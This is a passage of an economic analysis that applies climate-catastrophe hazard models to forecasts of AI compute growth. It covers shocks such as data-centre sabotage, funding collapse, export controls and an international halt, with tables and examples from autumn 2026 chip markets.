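where h is the hazard rate. Suppose that consumption would drop by 12%. With the curvature of utility that van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw use, which is 2, an extra dollar would then be worth 1/0.88² = 1.29 times as much as before. At a hazard of 2.5%, θ is 0.025 × 0.29, or 0.7% a year. The planner invests as though capital earned 0.7 percentage points more than it really does. In the simulation with a constant hazard of 2.5%, this leads to a capital stock 20% larger than that of a planner who ignores the risk.

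The "− 1" in the formula represents the effect Gjerde and colleagues found, in which a hazard acts like a higher discount rate. If nothing of value remained after the catastrophe, θ would equal −h and the planner would save less. In Eco-Business' *Climate catastrophe*, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw explain that the desire to prepare outweighs this discounting in their model, so the planner saves more.

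The next table adds ordinary climate damage and compares several catastrophes. The last column shows how much of the carbon price exists only to make the event less likely.

| Catastrophe the planner fears | Capital stock ($ trillion) | Carbon price ($ per ton of carbon dioxide) | Part that pays for lowering the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 378 | 15.4 | 0 |
| Productivity falls by 20% for good | 465 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
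| 20% of capital disappears | 433 | 18.5 | 2.5 |
| Carbon in the air jumps by 20% | 381 | 16.9 | 1.4 |

The shock in the third row is the closest to a strike on data centres. The payment for prevention is $2.5, 95% less than the $51.9 for a permanent loss of productivity. Preparation falls by much less. The planner still builds up 15% more capital than without the risk, compared with 23% more in the permanent case. If the shock then destroys 20% of this larger stock, $346 trillion remains, compared with $302 trillion without the extra saving.

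For temporary AI shocks, the climate models therefore support preparation ("self-insurance" in Lemoine and Traeger's terms) much more than prevention ("self-protection"). This result does not apply to a war that also kills people or destroys institutions, because those losses would last.

In the model, a planner who fears a loss of capital prepares by building up more of it. The larger capital stock burns more fuel, so this planner ends up with slightly more carbon in the air, and therefore a higher hazard, than one who ignores the risk. Extra computing power could similarly raise the hazard of sabotage if a rival felt threatened by it.

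The case for saving also depends on how quickly the damage arrives. In the later published version, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw found that the planner saves less rather than more if the harm takes long enough to arrive after tipping. A sudden loss of chips leaves no time to adjust, so the case for saving beforehand is stronger for chips than for a slowly melting ice sheet.

### Spare compute as precautionary capital

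A stockpile of idle chips would be an expensive form of this insurance. At GATE's depreciation rate, $100 of chips loses about $26 of its value in a year. If the chance of a crisis is 5% a year, the owner waits 20 years on average before needing the stockpile and spends about $520 maintaining its value. The stockpile is worthwhile only if a chip in a crisis is worth more than five times its normal price.

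The precautionary capital in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, however, consists of ordinary machines that produce goods every year, in greater numbers than the planner would otherwise want. The equivalent for AI is computing power that normally serves customers or less urgent research and can switch to the most important work after a disaster. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories, so a good deal of such capacity already exists. The compute-loss simulation uses this reserve when it assigns the surviving chips to the leading company.

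The reserve may be shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A company that kept growing at those relative rates would increase its share of the world's chips by a third every year, leaving fewer to requisition. Spare chips in the same region as the main data centres might also not survive the event.

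The reserve's usefulness depends on what the shock destroys. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, a 20% reserve equals about ten weeks of normal growth. After a one-time loss of chips, new deliveries would soon replace more of them than the reserve could. If the shock destroys the factories, no new chips arrive, and the reserve stays fully useful until it wears out.

### Five years instead of two centuries

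DSICE's default hazard of tipping is 0.5% a year when the planet is 2 °C warmer than the model's baseline. This gives a 63% chance of tipping over 200 years, but only 2.5% over a five-year takeoff. For the five-year risk to reach 63%, the hazard would have to be about 18% a year.

Political shocks have higher annual hazard rates than the tipping points in DSICE. Forecasters' answers imply a 5% to 10% chance per year of an invasion of Taiwan, or a 23% to 41% chance within five years. Hazard rates are therefore still worth adding to a short forecast, but the climate results about discounting are mostly unimportant over such a short period.

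Lontzek and colleagues conclude that damage from tipping deserves a low discount rate. They argue that this justifies strict climate policy on market grounds, without any moral judgement about later generations. But a lower rate matters mainly for distant harm. In the 2017 version of DSICE, the lower rate makes the present value of a dollar of damage 3.5 times as high if the damage is a century away, but raises it only from 83 to 89 cents if the damage is five years away.

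A fast takeoff could raise the discount rate. Extra consumption matters less to richer people, so economists discount future consumption more heavily when they expect rapid growth. If AI made consumption grow by 10% a year, as in Jones's example, a planner with a γ of 2 would discount later consumption by more than 20% a year.

A five-year takeoff can be as long as a climate simulation if length is measured by growth instead of years. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will grow almost a hundredfold in five years, an increase that would take an economy growing at 2% a year about 230 years. This is a fair reason to use a state-dependent hazard for risks that rise with AI capability, because a takeoff passes through many levels of capability in a short time. It does not help with earthquakes or wars over territory, which still have only five calendar years in which to happen.

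### Hazards that respond to expectations

A forecast that AI funding will collapse may lead lenders to withdraw their money, whereas a forecast that an ice sheet will collapse has no effect on the ice. On 5 November 2026, two days after American voters rejected data centres, shares in the companies that equip them fell sharply, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. The S&P 500 lost 4.4%, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. The vote could hardly have stopped much construction in two days, so investors were reacting to what they thought would follow.

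Reactions to an expected shock can multiply its risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a funding collapse is 5% if nobody expects one, and every 10 percentage points of expected risk add 6 points to the actual risk. Expected and actual risk then agree only at 12.5%, because 5% + 0.6 × 12.5% = 12.5%. If bad news raises the 5% to 7%, the risk rises from 12.5% to 17.5%. A modeller who added only those 2 points to the risk observed in a calm year would miss most of the increase.

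Expectations can also make an event less likely. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) raise the possibility that a Dutch chip-printing machine, rather than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons, will deter the next war over Taiwan. The expected losses are large. A war between the United States and China over the island would cut world output by more than 8%, according to a Bloomberg study reported by the Taiwanese site TechNews (*彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元*, 2026).

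If fear of such losses deters an attack, the probability of an attack depends on the size of the loss. New chip factories outside Taiwan would reduce the harm from a war but might also make one more likely. DSICE sets probability and loss separately, so it cannot represent this effect unless the modeller links them. Even the direction of the link is uncertain, because resilience could instead persuade a rival that an attack is pointless.

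Some climate-economics models have more than one decision-maker. In *Noncooperative and Cooperative Responses to Climate Catastrophes in the Global Economy*, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw divide the world into North and South and compare what the two regions do together with what they do separately. A model of two AI powers could use the same approach, with each side taking the other into account when it chooses its policy. But neither North nor South wants the catastrophe, whereas in a model of sabotage, the attacker wants to cause a catastrophe for the other country and chooses when it happens.

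### The best policy and the likely one

DSICE gives a 48% chance of tipping by 2200 if the world follows the planner's best policy. A forecaster needs the probability under the policies that governments and companies will actually adopt, which could be much higher. In the five-element model, tipping is several times more likely when the planner ignores the risk.

The hazard formulas can be used without a planner, because they work for any path of temperature or computing power. META, for example, has no planner and follows a fixed path of emissions. Prices for risk are harder to carry over to AI, because they require agreement that the event is bad.

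People disagree about whether a delay to AI is a loss. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a shock that delays superintelligence by two years. Someone who thinks each year of delay costs the world $1 trillion will expect a loss of $500 billion. Someone who thinks each extra year of safety research is worth $1 trillion more than the benefits it postpones will expect a gain of the same size. They can still agree on the probability of the shock and the length of the delay, so a takeoff model should report those and leave the valuation to its users.

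The disagreement extends to purely financial shocks. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) argues that falling share prices could make the industry more disciplined and steer money towards uses of AI that pay for themselves. On this view, some of the lost investment would have been wasted.

### How good the evidence is

DSICE bases its hazard rate on estimates from climate scientists who disagreed widely, and the two forecasting sites' yearly hazard rates for an invasion of Taiwan differ by a factor of two. Judged by the amount of disagreement, the political estimates do not look much worse than the climate ones.

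Forecasts of shocks to AI development can also be checked sooner than the climate scientists' answers, whose accuracy nobody will know before 2200. But a single case provides little evidence even in the short term. Suppose that the annual probability of an invasion initially seems equally likely to be 5% or 10%. After five years without an invasion, the probability that the lower rate is correct rises only from 50% to 57%. Forecasters can show their skill on hundreds of other political questions, but skill at predicting elections may not extend to predicting a war between nuclear powers.

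Climate hazards are also more stable than political ones. The physics of an ice sheet will be the same in 2100, and scientists can study it in simulations and in traces of past climates. An election or a new leader can suddenly change the chance of a war, and a forecast that uses last year's rate would miss the change. Modellers should therefore update their estimates of political hazards often and show results for a range of rates.

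### Four cases to classify

The climate models distinguish between a level loss, a growth loss and a regime shift. These categories also apply to AI, but the same event can fall into different categories depending on how people respond. The table assumes that the stock of chips would have grown 2.5-fold a year without a shock, and gives the actual stock as a share of that projection. It ignores wear, and the growth rates after each shock are invented.

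| Case | Growth after the shock | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chip factories destroyed | None for two years, then normal | 40% | 16% | 16% | Level loss |
| AI funding collapses | 1.5-fold for two years, then normal | 60% | 36% | 36% | Growth loss, then level loss |
| Tighter chip export controls | 2-fold for the targeted country | 80% | 64% | 33% | Growth loss for one country |
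| Binding international halt | None | 40% | 16% | 1% | Regime shift |

The destruction of factories and the international halt look identical in the first two years of data. A forecaster with only that data could not tell a level loss from a regime shift, and would have to judge from the cause whether growth was likely to resume.

Whether the loss of TSMC's factories counts as a regime shift depends on how quickly other companies could replace them. If replacement took 20 months, the industry would be permanently behind schedule but would grow as fast as before. If it took 15 years, a five-year forecast should treat the loss as a regime shift.

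### The share falls of autumn 2026

A collapse in funding slows the purchase of new chips but destroys none of the existing ones, so it is a growth loss for as long as it lasts. In the table's example, two years of slower growth leave the industry with 36% of the planned stock, equivalent to a delay of about 13 months, which remains even after investors return.

Share prices can fall a long way without such a collapse, as they did in autumn 2026. Chip shares lost more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that they had fallen that much two months in a row (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). On 4 December, the main index of chip shares fell another 6.4%. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026), attributes the panic to reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Its annualised revenue was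 $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below what the company had expected.

Other signs point away from a collapse. The chip index was still 35.9% higher on 2 December than at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026), and the fall two days later erased only part of that gain. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 4% to a record on the day the chip index fell by 6.4%. So the leading AI company may be able to raise money when weaker ones cannot, and a takeoff forecast depends mostly on the leader.

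Borrowing measures funding more directly than share prices do, and it gives more reason for concern. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that worldwide debt issuance for AI fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. Parekh still expects the data centres to be built, but more slowly. The fall in borrowing matters because, according to Croucher, most of the giant American cloud companies now spend more than they earn and increasingly borrow the difference. Epoch AI found that new computing capacity doubles every nine months, but this does not settle whether the build-out is slowing, because its figures for Nvidia ran only to July.

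The telecom boom of the late 1990s suggests that a funding collapse need not be a regime shift. Many of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt, but the networks survived and demand eventually caught up with their capacity. Chips are less durable than cables, though. At GATE's depreciation rate, only 22% of today's computing power would be left after five years without new purchases, so AI companies could not wait long for demand to return.

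A regime shift would require a lasting change in how investors make decisions. If lenders concluded that AI companies should never again spend more than they earn, growth in computing power would depend on growth in revenue. Lenders could keep applying that rule even after interest rates and share prices had recovered.

### Export controls and an international halt

Tighter chip export controls mainly change which country has the chips. The world's total stock might hardly shrink, because other buyers could take the chips China does not get. The controls might therefore cause no loss in a model of the leading project, but they would cause a large one in a model of the race between countries.

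For China, the export controls resemble a growth loss. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, expected the gap in AI capability to widen as the controls took effect if existing technical trends continued (CNAS, 2025). Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, credits the controls with part of the American lead in computing power. If China's stock of computing power doubled every year while America's grew 2.5-fold, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would about triple in five years.

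The current gap in computing capacity between the US and China is easier to observe than its cause. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. This comparison covers two sites rather than each country's total capacity, and it does not show how much China would have built without export controls.

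Governments can lift export controls, but the effects may be permanent. If the controls led China to build a complete chip industry of its own, that industry would still exist after they ended, and Chinese companies might not return to American suppliers. This would be a tipping point in Lemoine and Traeger's strict sense, since removing the cause would not undo the change. The new industry would also turn China's growth loss from the controls into a gain.

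A binding international halt is the clearest regime shift of the four, because it changes the rule by which AI progresses. In GATE, more spending always leads to more effective compute, but this would not hold under a halt. Unlike the loss of an ice sheet, though, a halt lasts only as long as governments enforce it, so it can be treated as an absorbing state only if the forecast ends before the halt does.

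Whether the delay outlasts the treaty depends on what the treaty covers. If it stopped large training runs but not chip production, the stock of chips could grow almost sixteenfold in three years. Developers could use all of those chips once the treaty ended, and progress might soon return to its old path. If the treaty also stopped chip production, three years of growth in the chip stock would be missing and the delay would remain.

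A hazard rate also represents a halt to AI development poorly, because governments would impose the halt deliberately, perhaps in response to the forecast itself. As with other regulation, separate forecasts with and without a halt would be more useful than an average of the two.
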